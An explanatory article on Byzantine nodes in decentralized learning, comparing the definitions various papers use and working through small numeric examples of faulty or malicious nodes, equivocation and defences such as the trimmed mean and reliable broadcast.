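# Byzantine nodes in decentralized learning: the definition, and how it differs from crashes, silence and noise

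## Training a model over a network without a server

Decentralized learning trains a machine-learning model on data spread over many computers, with no central machine to gather the data or direct the work. Each computer keeps its own copy of the model, adjusts it to its own data and exchanges it with a few others, so that over many rounds the copies converge on one shared model. A computer that departs from this procedure, whether because of a broken chip, a software bug or an intruder, can spoil the model on every other machine. Researchers call such a computer a Byzantine node and distinguish it from one that fails in a milder way, such as by crashing.

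The more familiar arrangement uses a central server. In federated learning, for instance, phones or hospitals compute changes to a model on data that never leave them, and the server averages those changes and sends back the new model. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (Yang, Gang and Bajwa, 2019) calls this arrangement "distributed" and keeps "decentralized" for networks without a server, but notes that other authors use the two words interchangeably or with the meanings reversed. A server is a single point of failure and can become a bottleneck for traffic, and in some systems, such as networks of self-driving cars or swarms of robots, it would cost too much to build one in. *On the Convergence of Decentralized Gradient Descent* (Yuan, Ling and Yin, 2013) gives the example of radios that search for unused frequencies. Each radio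 measures the signal at its own location, and exchanging messages with a nearby radio is fast and takes little energy. The paper does not claim that total traffic is lower, since methods without a server tend to need more rounds.

### A graph, local data and a shared goal

The usual model of the network is a graph with n nodes, one for each computer, and an edge between every two nodes that can exchange messages directly. Nodes joined by an edge are neighbours. The graph must be connected, meaning that a path of edges links every pair of nodes; otherwise information in one part of the network could never reach the rest. A node may have only a few neighbours, even in a large network.

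Each node j has training data that no other node sees. These data determine a local loss f_j(w), a number that is high when the model w fits node j's examples badly and low when it fits them well. Here w stands for the list of adjustable numbers that make up the model, which may be one number or billions. The shared goal is a model that minimises the average of the local losses:

F(w) = (1/n) · [f_1(w) + f_2(w) + … + f_n(w)]

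No node can compute F by itself, because that would take every node's data. *BRIDGE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2019), a paper on a fault-tolerant training method, therefore restates the goal for a network. Each node j holds its own copy w_j of the model, and the nodes together minimise the average of the f_j(w_j) under the condition, called consensus, that all the copies are equal. Without this condition, each node would train alone and fit the model only to its own data.

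At the model that minimises F, the slopes of the local losses cancel out across the network, but the slope at any single node is usually not zero, so node j could still lower its own loss by moving away from the shared model. The more the nodes' data differ (the literature calls this heterogeneity), the more strongly local training pulls nodes away from the shared model, and the exchange of models has to counteract this at every step.

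### What a node does at each step

In Yang and Bajwa's description, a node updates its model at each step by an agreed rule g_j and sends the result to all its neighbours. The rule uses the node's current model, its own data and the messages it has received.

The standard choice of rule is decentralized gradient descent. Its roots go back at least to Tsitsiklis, Bertsekas and Athans (1984), in *Distributed Asynchronous Deterministic and Stochastic Gradient Optimization Algorithms*, who showed that gradient methods still converge when separate processors run them, provided that the delays between messages are not too long. For the present form, papers usually cite Nedić and Ozdaglar (2009), in *Distributed subgradient methods for multi-agent optimization*. Node j computes

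w_j(t+1) = Σ_i a_ji · w_i(t) − ρ(t) · ∇f_j(w_j(t))

where t counts the steps and the sum runs over node j itself and its neighbours.

The sum is a weighted average of models, where the weight a_ji sets how much node i's model counts at node j, and the weights at each node add up to one. Without the rest of the formula, this is an averaging procedure much older than its use in machine learning. Each node repeatedly replaces its value with an average over its neighbourhood, and the nodes' values gradually converge. *Gradient tracking and variance reduction for decentralized optimization and machine learning* (2020) describes this procedure as the basic building block of these methods.

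That common value is the true mean of the starting values if the weights that each node gives out also add up to one. Equal weighting, in which every node counts itself and each neighbour equally, does not always meet this condition. *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning* (Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues, 2026) shows that under equal weighting a node's long-run influence is proportional to its number of neighbours plus one. For three nodes in a line, the middle one gets 3/7 of the influence and each end gets 2/7. If all nodes have the same number of neighbours, they have equal influence.

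The second part of the formula is the gradient step. The gradient ∇f_j(w_j) gives the direction in which node j's loss rises fastest, so subtracting a small multiple of it, set by the step size ρ(t), lowers the loss. Node j's data affect the update only through this step, and its neighbours affect it only through the average. With the average alone, the nodes would agree on a mixture of their starting models and learn nothing. The gradient steps move the shared model towards the minimum of F.

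Papers differ on the order of averaging and training. In the formula above, a node computes its gradient at its old model, so it can start while messages are still arriving. Palmieri and colleagues have each node average first and then train from the averaged model, sometimes for several local steps before the next exchange.

### Five nodes with one number each

A small example shows the rule at work. Take five nodes, A to E, each joined to all the others, and let the model be a single number. The nodes start with these values:

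| Node | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

With plain averaging, every node gives each of the five values a weight of 1/5. The values add up to 5.0, so all five nodes compute 1.0 and reach consensus in one step.

This becomes a learning problem if each starting value v_j summarizes node j's data and the local loss is half the squared distance from it, f_j(w) = ½(w − v_j)². The average of the five losses is lowest at the mean of the five numbers, which is 1.0 again, so plain averaging finds the best shared model here without any gradient steps. In real training, the nodes don't start with their best local models, so they need gradient steps as well.

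When gradient steps are added with a fixed step size of 0.1, the nodes never quite agree, even though all of them follow the algorithm correctly. After the first step, all five nodes are at 1.0. At the next step, node D's gradient is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, which moves D to 1.02, while E's gradient moves E to 0.98. Averaging pulls them back and the gradients push them out again, until D settles near 1.018, B near 1.009, C near 0.991 and E near 0.982.

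*Unified Analysis of Decentralized Gradient Descent* (Larsson and Michelusi, 2025) bounds this gap for smooth, strongly convex losses (roughly bowl-shaped, with a single minimum). The bound grows with the step size, the differences between the local losses, and how poorly the graph is connected. For the five nodes, the bound is 0.032 and the actual distance is 0.029, both measured over all the nodes together. If each node instead takes its gradient step first and then averages the results, the gap disappears in a fully connected network. The other common remedy, which Yang and Bajwa use, is to shrink the step size towards zero, slowly enough that the step sizes still sum to infinity.

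Too large a step size can prevent training from converging. Yuan and colleagues give an example with three nodes that all have the same loss, which is lowest at 1. If the nodes start at 1, 0 and 2 and the step size is at a critical level, the second and third nodes swap values forever. Above that level, the values grow without bound. Failure to converge is therefore not in itself evidence of a faulty node.

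### Why there is no referee

Suppose that node E fails subtly. It correctly sends 0.8 in the first step, but keeps sending 0.8 in every later step instead of the average it should have computed. Without gradient steps, the other four nodes reach 1.0 after one step, then (4 × 1.0 + 0.8)/5 = 0.96, then 0.928, and each further step moves them a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.8. After twenty steps they are at about 0.803. Yang and colleagues call this a "lazy" strategy and note that it breaks decentralized gradient descent as well as plain averaging. A second such node, repeating a different number, would prevent the others from agreeing at all.

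None of E's messages looks odd, since 0.8 is no further from the mean than the 1.2 from D, which is honest, and was E's true value at the start. Detection is easier in this example than in real training because every node receives all five values and the rule has no gradient, so A could work out what E should have sent and notice the difference. In real training, A can't do this because E's correct result depends on a gradient computed from data that only E holds and, in a sparser network, on messages from nodes that are not A's neighbours. Almost any model E sends could have come from an honest node with unusual data.

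Byzantine nodes can also disrupt training that uses a server. If the server simply averages gradients, one faulty node can cancel the sum of all the others and replace it with any gradient, as Yang and colleagues show. But the server receives every node's message and can compare them before it acts, and the usual analysis assumes that the server itself is trustworthy. A decentralized network has no such machine. Each node receives only what its neighbours send to it, not what they send to others. Yang and Bajwa conclude that an honest node cannot tell its Byzantine neighbours from its honest ones, so it has to keep exchanging models with both. It can treat all incoming values with caution, for example by dropping the most extreme ones before it averages. But it has to choose alone which values to drop, and it will sometimes drop an honest value and keep a false one.

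### Where the word comes from

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) studied this problem for processors that must agree on a value such as the time or a sensor reading. Without faults, it is usually enough for the processors to exchange values and take some kind of average. But a faulty processor may report different values to different processors, so that each computes a different average. The paper proved that exact agreement despite b faulty processors requires at least 3b + 1 processors in total, unless something such as a digital signature stops the faulty ones from altering the messages they pass on. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) introduced the word "Byzantine". In it, several generals of the Byzantine army surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must all settle on the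 same plan, and a few traitors, who "may do anything they wish", must not be able to make them adopt a bad one.

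## The definition of a Byzantine node, clause by clause

The traitors in the story of the Byzantine generals may do anything, which is too vague to settle whether a given computer in a training run is one of them. A usable definition first has to fix what a node ought to do. Yang and Bajwa (2017), in *ByRDiE*, take this from the two tasks of each step, updating by the rule g_j and broadcasting the result. Their Definition 1 classes node j as Byzantine if, "during any iteration", it does at least one of the following:

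- it updates its model with a function g′_j that differs from g_j
- it broadcasts "some value other than the intended update" to its neighbours

Yang and Bajwa repeated the definition in *BRIDGE* two years later and changed only the symbols. In this section, the rule clause is the condition on the update, and the message clause is the condition on the broadcast. A node is Byzantine if it violates either clause at even one step, and honest otherwise.

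The rule clause compares the function a node applies with the function assigned to that node. Node A may weight its neighbours differently from node B without any fault, because g_A and g_B are separate rules. A node can also break the clause without any visible effect. Once all five nodes in the earlier example hold 1.0, a node that skips the averaging still ends up with 1.0. Under a literal reading of Definition 1, that node is Byzantine even though its result is correct.

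The "intended update" in the message clause could mean the value that g_j would have produced or the value that the node actually computed. These differ only if the node used the wrong rule, which already makes it Byzantine under the rule clause, so both readings classify the same nodes as Byzantine. Below, a true message is one that reports the model the node actually holds.

"During any iteration" means during at least one, so the label covers the whole run, including the steps before the first deviation. In *FedSharp*, Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested a training method for 500 rounds against attackers that behave honestly for the first 20. Under Definition 1 these nodes are Byzantine from round 1, though no inspection of their first 20 rounds could have revealed it. The same wording means that the fault bound b counts nodes, regardless of how often each one fails. A node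 that goes wrong once in a million steps counts as much toward b as one that goes wrong at every step. If a brief fault strikes a different node each day, every node eventually counts as Byzantine, even if no two are ever faulty at once.

### Ancestry in resilient consensus

The wording grew out of research on consensus, where each node holds a number and the nodes have to agree on one value without training anything. Zhang and Sundaram (2011), in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*, gave each node i a function f_i that computes its next value from its own value and its neighbours' values. They call a node normal if it applies f_i at every time-step, and malicious otherwise. This definition contains only the rule clause, and it settles the meaning of "any", since a single missed step makes a node malicious. They needed no message clause because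 they had wireless networks in mind, where all of a node's neighbours hear the same transmission.

In *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries Using Only Local Information*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012) define a malicious node as one that departs from its prescribed update "for at least one time-step" and conveys the same value to every neighbour. They also treat continuous-time systems, where a deviation must last for more than an instant to count.

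*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) uses the form with two clauses joined by "or". A node is Byzantine if at some time-step it either "does not send the same value to all of its neighbors" or applies a different function. A malicious node also applies a different function at some time-step, but it always sends its current value to all its neighbours. Malicious nodes are therefore one kind of Byzantine node.

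Definition 1 closely resembles this, but its message clause is wider. LeBlanc and colleagues count a node's messages as faulty when they differ from one another, whereas Yang and Bajwa count them as faulty when they differ from the correct update. Suppose E correctly computes 1.0, stores it, and then sends 0.8 to all four neighbours. The four messages agree and E applied the correct function. E is therefore neither Byzantine nor malicious under a literal reading of the 2013 article, but it is Byzantine under Definition 1.

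The gap does little harm in consensus problems, because only the number that E sends affects anyone. An analyst can treat 0.8 as E's value and conclude that E computed it with a wrong function. In machine learning the stored model also matters, since somebody may want to use it. That gives more reason to distinguish what a node holds from what it sends. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel make the same distinction for distributed systems in general in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, where they write that a faulty node "may corrupt its local state and send arbitrary messages".

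### Right or wrong rule, true or false message

The two clauses give four combinations. In the table, all five nodes have just exchanged their starting values, so each should now hold 1.0 and send 1.0.

| Rule | Message | E holds | E sends | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 1.0 | 1.0 | Honest |
| Wrong | True | 0.8 | 0.8 | Byzantine |
| Right | False | 1.0 | 0.8 | Byzantine |
| Wrong | False | 0.8 | 1.3 | Byzantine |

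The node that holds 0.8 and sends 0.8 is the "lazy" node from the earlier example. It never updates its value, and it reports that value truthfully. The node that holds 1.0 and sends 0.8 computes correctly but misreports the result. In both cases, nodes A to D receive 0.8 and compute 0.96. They receive only the message, so they can't tell whether the node followed a wrong rule or sent a false value.

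Some computer scientists avoid the distinction by defining correctness in terms of a node's inputs and outputs. *The Fault Detection Problem*, by Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, defines a node as correct if some sequence of internal states, starting from the prescribed one, would explain its outputs given its inputs, even if the node never passed through those states. Suppose E holds 0.8 but sends 1.0, which is what it should have sent. E is Byzantine under the rule clause but correct under Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's definition, unless it also passes the bad model to its own user.

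A node that detects an error may be unable to tell which node caused it. In an example from Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, nodes F and H should each send a number from 1 to 10 to node D, which adds them and forwards the sum to K. If K receives 23, which exceeds the maximum possible sum of 20, F or H may have sent too large a number, or D may have added badly or reported a false sum. K can conclude only that at least one of the three is faulty. Similarly, in decentralized learning, a neighbour that sends an odd model may have broken the rule, or it may have applied the rule faithfully to bad values from nodes further away.

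A wrong rule and a false message differ in the node's internal state, and the difference starts to matter if the node goes back to correct behaviour. Suppose E deviates once, as in the middle two rows of the table, and then follows the rule. If E stored 0.8, it averages that with four values of 1.0 and gets 0.96, like every other node, and the network stays at 0.96. If E stored 1.0 but sent 0.8, it still has 1.0 after averaging, while the others have 0.96. E then sends 1.0, and the next average is (4 × 0.96 + 1.0)/5 = 0.968, where all five nodes stay. The false message does slightly less damage than the wrong rule because E still had a correct copy of the model.

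The repair differs too. A machine with a sound model and a broken transmitter can rejoin once its transmitter is fixed, but a machine with a corrupted model must first recover a good one from a backup or from its neighbours. Under Definition 1, both machines stay Byzantine even after they are repaired.

### Cause, intent and ruined neighbours

Neither clause depends on why a node deviates. Yang and Bajwa give cyber attacks, malfunctioning equipment and undetected failures as examples of causes. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network asynchrony, biases in local datasets and attackers. Biased data do not fit Definition 1, because a node can apply the right rule to them. A bug that makes a node add the gradient instead of subtracting it produces the same g′_j and the same messages as an intruder's deliberate change to the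 same step, so the other nodes need the same protection against both.

Some recent papers nevertheless describe Byzantine nodes as acting with intent. Sinha and colleagues write that Byzantine nodes corrupt their models intentionally, while noise on a wireless link does so unintentionally. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) says in its introduction that malicious or faulty nodes send bad updates "with the intent to corrupt the global model", although a faulty disk has no intent. The formal model of Sinha and colleagues drops the motive and specifies only what the nodes know and may send. The threat model in *GISKARD* keeps the motive, describing an adversary that aims to undermine the privacy and correctness of the aggregation. But it also lets corrupted nodes depart from the protocol in any way, which covers accidental faults.

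Under the definition, a node is also still benign if another node has corrupted its model. The rule g_j takes the neighbours' messages as inputs. If these are bad, the correct output is bad as well, and a node that computes and sends that output passes both tests. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) analyses a Byzantine node that tries to add a chosen error to the model of a node several links away, and still calls the distant node benign. With plain averaging and a weight of 1/3 at each link, an error of 27 in the first message becomes 9 at the first node, 3 at the second and 1 at the third, even though all three nodes follow the rule correctly.

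A node should not be classified as Byzantine because its model is poor. Otherwise, every node that a bad message reached would become Byzantine, then every node that those nodes reached, and in a connected network the count would soon include everyone. A bound such as "at most b Byzantine nodes" would then be useless. Honest nodes with ruined models also still count in the training objective. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) defines the target as the model that minimises the average loss over the honest nodes, including those the attack has hit hardest.

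### Why no weighted average survives one Byzantine node

Let E send 100 in the first step, while the other four nodes send their true starting values. Each of them computes

(1.0 + 1.1 + 0.9 + 1.2 + 100)/5 = 104.2/5 = 20.84

where the correct answer was 1.0. E may have sent 100 because a memory error changed its model to 100, or it may have held 0.8 and sent something else. The average is 20.84 in either case, and A to D remain honest at 20.84.

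E can also set the average to any value U it wants. The other four values add up to 4.2, so E sends 5U − 4.2. To make the average 1.3, for example, it sends 2.3, which looks far less suspicious than 100.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this works against every weighted sum. Their setting has a server that combines vectors V_1 to V_n from n computers into

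F = λ_1·V_1 + λ_2·V_2 + … + λ_n·V_n

where none of the weights λ_i is zero. Suppose that computer n is Byzantine and that U is the vector it wants the server to adopt. It sends

V_n = (1/λ_n) · [U − λ_1·V_1 − … − λ_(n−1)·V_(n−1)]

When the server multiplies this by λ_n, the weight disappears, all the honest contributions cancel, and F = U. This works for any honest vectors and any U, so one Byzantine computer has complete control and can stop the training from ever converging. If the Byzantine computer has a smaller weight, it just has to send a larger vector. A weight of zero would end the attack, as Blanchard and colleagues note, but the server would have to know which computer is Byzantine.

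The same argument applies to a network without a server. Node j's next model is a weighted sum of the models it receives minus a gradient step. A Byzantine neighbour that knows the rest of the formula can solve for the message that gives node j whatever next model it chooses. If its neighbours use different weights or have different gradients, a message that puts one of them exactly at U will put another somewhere else, so the Byzantine node needs a separate message for each neighbour it wants to control exactly. An attacker who only wants to wreck the training can send everyone the same huge number.

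The proof depends on weights that don't change with the values. It doesn't apply to the trimmed mean in *BRIDGE*, where the values determine which ones a node drops. With b = 1, node A discards the largest and smallest of its neighbours' values, 100 and 0.9, and averages 1.1 and 1.2 with its own 1.0. A, B and D each get 1.1, and C gets about 1.07. None of these is the correct 1.0, but all lie within the range of the honest nodes' starting values and would stay there even if E sent a million.

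### Rules with a random element

Yang and Bajwa allow the rule g_j to be "deterministic or stochastic", and in practice it is nearly always stochastic. Computing a gradient from all the data at every step takes too much computation for most nodes, so in stochastic gradient descent a node computes it from a small random sample of its data. The intended update then has a range of possible values, each with a probability.

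Suppose that E's data consist of two examples, 0.3 and 1.3, whose mean is E's starting value of 0.8. E now holds 1.0, picks one example at random and takes a gradient step of size 0.1 towards it. The result is 0.93 if E picks 0.3 and 1.03 if it picks 1.3, so E should send each value half the time. Now suppose a bug makes E always pick 0.3. E is Byzantine from the first step at which the bug replaces the random draw, because g_E calls for a random choice. But E's message at this step is 0.93, which an honest node could also send, so even an auditor with a copy of E's data could not tell from that one message whether E was Byzantine.

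A long series of messages is better evidence. An honest node picks the same one of two examples twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts, so the auditor would grow suspicious of such a run. E's neighbours could not make this check, because they do not have E's data. If E had to take its random numbers from a published list, the rule would prescribe one exact value at each step, and the auditor could again prove a deviation from a single message.

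Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest gradients vary around the true gradient and equal it on average. A Byzantine node can send gradients that stay within this normal variation but always err in the same direction. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) says that the strongest attacks known at the time worked this way, hiding in the variance of good gradients and building up a bias over time. Such a node breaks the protocol at every step, even though an honest node could have sent any one of its messages.

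### Definitions that name only the message, or the whole protocol

Much of the literature uses only the message clause. The introduction by He and colleagues describes a Byzantine node as one that can deviate from the algorithm and send arbitrary messages, but their formal model includes only the messages. In that model, an honest node takes a gradient step and sends the result. For a Byzantine node, the formula has an asterisk instead of the result, which means the node can send any vector. *Basil* (2021), which trains a model by passing it around a ring of nodes, uses the same asterisk.

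A theorem about the honest nodes' models can define Byzantine nodes by their messages alone, because the rest of the network affects these models only through messages. A method that withstands arbitrary messages also withstands every wrong rule that could have produced them. However, the two kinds of definition classify some nodes differently. Under Definition 1, a node is Byzantine only if it deviates. He and colleagues divide the nodes into two sets in advance, and those in the Byzantine set may send anything, including the correct value. If an intruder takes over a machine and then lets it run normally, the machine is Byzantine in their sense but not under Definition 1. Their training goal leaves out that machine's data, while a goal that averages over all nodes that never deviate would include it.

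Touat and colleagues instead refer to the whole protocol. Honest nodes "strictly follow" it, and Byzantine nodes may depart from it in any manner. Besides updates and broadcasts, their protocol uses cryptography to hide each node's model from the others. A group of nodes could therefore compute every update and send every message correctly, while secretly pooling what they have received to reconstruct somebody's private data. Touat and colleagues include this among the things that corrupted nodes may do. Under Definition 1 all these nodes are honest, because it covers only the correctness of training, not privacy.

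Taherpour and Wang (2026) use the word more narrowly in *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting*. They separate Byzantine nodes from "lazy" ones, which may replay old updates but otherwise take part correctly in the network's record-keeping. A replayed update normally differs from the intended one, so Definition 1 would count both groups as Byzantine. A network with ten lazy nodes and five Byzantine ones in their sense has fifteen Byzantine nodes under Definition 1, so a reader comparing how many faults two methods tolerate has to check which definition each paper uses.

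### What the two clauses leave open

Definition 1 specifies which nodes are Byzantine but not what they know. Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine nodes know everything, including the other nodes' vectors and the rule for combining them, and He and colleagues assume much the same. In 2012, LeBlanc and colleagues put this assumption in a remark after the definition. This assumption matters in practice because E could not have aimed for exactly 1.3 without knowing that the other values add up to 4.2.

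The clauses also leave open whether Byzantine nodes can work together. Blanchard and colleagues discuss a rule that picks the received vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. The rule withstands one Byzantine node but fails against two. One node sends a vector so distant that it pulls the average of all the vectors away from the honest ones. The other sends a vector close to that displaced average, and the rule selects this second vector. Each node would be Byzantine without the other, so their cooperation has to be a separate assumption in the analysis.

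The number of Byzantine nodes is also a separate assumption. Yang and Bajwa let b be an upper limit on this number, so nobody needs to know it exactly. Touat and colleagues assume that fewer than a quarter of the nodes are Byzantine and that the attacker chooses them before the protocol starts. *Basil* rules out forged identities, which would let one machine pose as many nodes and make any limit on the number of Byzantine nodes meaningless.

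Neither clause covers a node that applies the right rule to corrupted data. Silence is harder to classify because a node that sends nothing has not, strictly speaking, sent a wrong value. Blanchard and colleagues avoid this problem by having the server treat a missing vector as a vector of zeros. If the correct value is 1.0, the message clause covers both a node that sends 0.8 to everyone and a node that sends 0.8 to A and 1.2 to B. Definition 1 therefore puts the two in one class, although LeBlanc and colleagues had separated them.

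## Sending different values to different neighbours

If node E sends 0.8 to A and 1.2 to B, the two neighbours work from different information, and neither can detect this unless they compare messages. Computer scientists call sending conflicting values in this way equivocation. A network that has to withstand equivocation needs more nodes and links than one in which every node must send the same value to all its neighbours.

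### A wide and a narrow sense of "Byzantine"

In research on consensus, a malicious node breaks the update rule but sends the same value to all its neighbours. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues write in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (2012) that a malicious node differs from a Byzantine node only in its "capacity for deceit". The definition does not mention motive, so a node with a software bug can count as malicious.

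Yuan and Ishii (2025), in *Resilient Quantized Consensus in Multi-Hop Relay Networks*, still use the two words this way. Their formal definition, read literally, requires a Byzantine node to send its neighbours different values at every step, which would exclude malicious nodes. But they add that all malicious nodes are Byzantine, while not all Byzantine nodes are malicious. A Byzantine node in their sense can therefore send its neighbours different values but doesn't have to.

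Some engineers use "Byzantine" more narrowly. In slides on NASA's website, Driscoll defines a Byzantine fault as "any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers" and warns that the word does not mean "bizarre". In this sense, a node that sends 1.00 to one neighbour and 1.01 to another has a Byzantine fault, but a node that sends a million to all its neighbours does not, because they all see the same number.

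Such faults can arise without an attacker. A worn transmitter may output a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1. According to NASA's *System Agreement Failures*, the space shuttle's systems failed to agree several times because they mishandled Byzantine faults. The mechanism that should have detected and isolated the fault is typically badly designed, and NASA advises looking for the cause of such failures there more than in the physical event that started the trouble.

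The message clause in Yang and Bajwa's definition, under which a node "broadcasts some value" other than the intended one, leaves open whether the node can send different values to different neighbours. That depends on the medium. On a radio channel, all neighbours in range receive the same transmission. Over the internet, a node usually broadcasts by sending each neighbour a separate copy, and the copies can differ. Yuan and Ishii therefore consider the malicious model reasonable for wireless sensors and robots, and say that researchers generally assume the Byzantine model for networks with separate links. If hospitals exchange models over the internet, a guarantee that covers only malicious nodes would not protect them against a node that sends them different values.

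### Pulling the honest nodes apart

In the network of five fully connected nodes, suppose that E sends 6 to A and B and −4 to C and D. The four honest nodes send their true starting values, which add up to 4.2. With plain averaging, the results are

A and B: (4.2 + 6)/5 = 2.04

C and D: (4.2 − 4)/5 = 0.04

The mean of the four honest nodes is 1.04, the same as if E had sent 1.0 to everyone. But the gap between the highest and lowest honest values has grown from 0.3 to 2.0. If E next sends 11.04 to A and B and −8.96 to C and D, A and B move to 3.04 and C and D move to −0.96. The gap is now 4.0, but the mean is still 1.04, so anyone who monitored only the average model would see nothing wrong.

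A malicious node could not make A to D disagree here, because it sends every neighbour the same value. All four would average the same five numbers with equal weights and agree after one step. In a sparser network, a malicious node can still cause disagreement, because only some of the honest nodes receive its value.

E can keep the others apart without sending extreme values. He et al. devised the dissensus attack, in which the attacker works out which way a node's honest neighbours would move its value, then sends that node a value that moves it the other way. In the five-node network, E can cancel the honest neighbours' influence exactly by sending 0.8 to A, 1.3 to B, 0.3 to C and 1.8 to D. A then computes (4.2 + 0.8)/5 = 1.0, the value it started with, and B, C and D stay at 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2. Averaging changes nothing, even though E sends A its true value. A stronger version of the attack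 drives the nodes further apart at every step.

Lie He and colleagues tried the attack on two fully connected groups of nodes, with a single link between the groups and attackers on both sides. The honest nodes used a defence that limits how far any one neighbour can move a node's model. As the attackers' messages gained weight, the honest nodes' models became much less accurate. At high weights, averaging all the honest models produced a less accurate model than averaging those within either group, which suggests that each group had settled on a different solution.

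As He and colleagues prove, no consensus algorithm can guarantee a small error on such a network with even one Byzantine node. They measure the threat by the weight of the attackers' links. The number of attackers matters less, because one node linked to all the others can send each of them a different message.

The trimmed mean limits the damage from equivocation without detecting it. With b = 1, A and B discard the 6 and C and D discard the −4, each along with one honest value at the other extreme. The results are 1.1 for A and B, 1.0 for C and about 1.03 for D. All four are within the range of the honest starting values, but the largest gap between them is 0.1, compared with 0.03 when E sent 100 to everyone. A to D aren't guaranteed to reach exactly the same value unless they find out what E sent to the others.

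### What exact agreement requires of the network

In exact agreement, all honest nodes must end with the same value, and it must be one that an honest node started with. Three nodes with separate links can't guarantee this if one may be faulty. Suppose E tells A its value is 0 and tells B it is 1. When B tells A that it received 1, A can't tell whether E sent different values or B is lying. On a shared radio channel, A would have heard what E told B, and three nodes would be enough.

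If some nodes are not neighbours, messages between them must pass through other nodes, which may change them. Whether the receiver can recover the original message then depends on the graph's connectivity, the smallest number of nodes whose removal would split the graph. A line of nodes has connectivity 1 and a ring has connectivity 2. (A fully connected graph cannot be split this way, and its connectivity is defined as n − 1.) By Menger's theorem, any two nodes in a graph with connectivity k are joined by k routes that share no intermediate nodes. If at most b nodes are faulty, at most b of these routes contain a faulty node. With 2b + 1 routes, at least b + 1 copies of a message arrive unchanged, so the receiver can go by the majority. With only 2b routes, there could be b true copies and b false ones, which leaves no majority.

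Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya (2019), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model*, worked out how much of this is due to equivocation. They studied graphs whose links carry messages in both directions, in a network where all nodes work in step and know the whole graph. For separate links, earlier research had established that exact agreement is possible if and only if

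- n ≥ 3b + 1, and
- the connectivity is at least 2b + 1.

If all of a node's neighbours hear the same message, Khan and colleagues proved that the conditions become

- connectivity of at least ⌊3b/2⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down, and
- at least 2b neighbours for every node.

The smallest network with separate links that can tolerate one faulty node has four nodes, each linked to the other three. When neighbours overhear each other, a ring of five nodes also works, although it has only two routes between any two nodes.

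Khan and colleagues use this ring to show why overhearing helps. Let the order be A, B, E, D, C, with C next to A. A sends a message to D in both directions, and E changes it before passing it on. D receives two versions and can't tell which is right. But B, on E's other side, also hears the changed version and reports E to A. A can't tell whether the accusation is true, but it knows that either B or E is faulty. Since only one node is faulty, C must be honest, so from then on A can trust any message from D that comes through C. With separate links, E could have changed the message to D without B noticing.

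A faulty node with a radio might still transmit two versions of a message one after the other. In *Byzantine Consensus under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan and Vaidya, 2019), the honest neighbours forward the first version and ignore the second. They all forward the same version because they all heard both.

Khan and colleagues also cover networks in which at most t of the b faulty nodes can equivocate. The connectivity must then be at least

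⌊3(b − t)/2⌋ + 2t + 1

This gives the broadcast result for t = 0 and the result for separate links for t = b. There is also a condition on neighbours. If t is zero, every node needs at least 2b of them. Otherwise, every group of up to t nodes needs at least 2b + 1 neighbours outside the group. For b = 4, the requirements are:

| Faulty nodes that can equivocate (t) | Connectivity | Neighbours | Smallest possible network |
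|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 + 0 + 1 = 7 | 8 for every node | 9 nodes |
| 2 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | 9 for every group of one or two nodes | 11 nodes |
| 4 | 0 + 8 + 1 = 9 | 9 for every group of one to four nodes | 13 nodes |

The last column follows from the neighbour condition. With t = 4, for example, a group of four nodes needs nine neighbours, so the network needs at least thirteen nodes. Equivocation therefore raises the required connectivity only from 7 to 9, but it raises the minimum number of nodes from 9 to 13.

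Even when these conditions are met, agreement can take a lot of communication. The general algorithm of Khan and colleagues goes through every possible set of up to b faulty nodes, and for each set, all the nodes send their values across the whole network. With thirteen nodes and b = 4, there are 1,093 such sets. If no node can equivocate and the connectivity is at least 2b, a different algorithm needs only a number of rounds proportional to n. For b = 4, this requires a connectivity of 8 instead of 7.

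The nodes in these results also agree on a single bit, whereas a model may have billions of numbers. In training, each node usually averages some of its neighbours' values and repeats this many times. Khan and colleagues point out that simple methods of this kind need better-connected networks than the conditions in their paper require, and reach only approximate agreement in finite time.

### Forcing a node to commit to one value

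Another approach is to stop equivocation before nodes average the values. In the reliable broadcast protocol, a node sends its value to all the others, and each of them repeats what it received to everyone. A node announces that it is ready to accept a value only after n − b nodes have repeated it. If n ≥ 3b + 1, any two groups of n − b nodes share at least b + 1 members. At least one of these is honest and repeats only one value, so two different values cannot both be repeated by n − b nodes.

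In the five-node network with b = 1, four nodes must repeat a value before the honest nodes accept it. If E sends 6 to A and B and −4 to C and D, at most three nodes repeat each value, including E itself, so the honest nodes accept neither. They average their own four values and all get 1.05. If E sends 6 to A, B and C and −4 only to D, the 6 can reach four repeats. The protocol guarantees that either all honest nodes accept a value or none do, so D also ends up with 6, and all four compute the same bad value, 2.04. In the terms of LeBlanc and colleagues, reliable broadcast turns a Byzantine node into a malicious one, which can still lie but only by giving every node the same false value.

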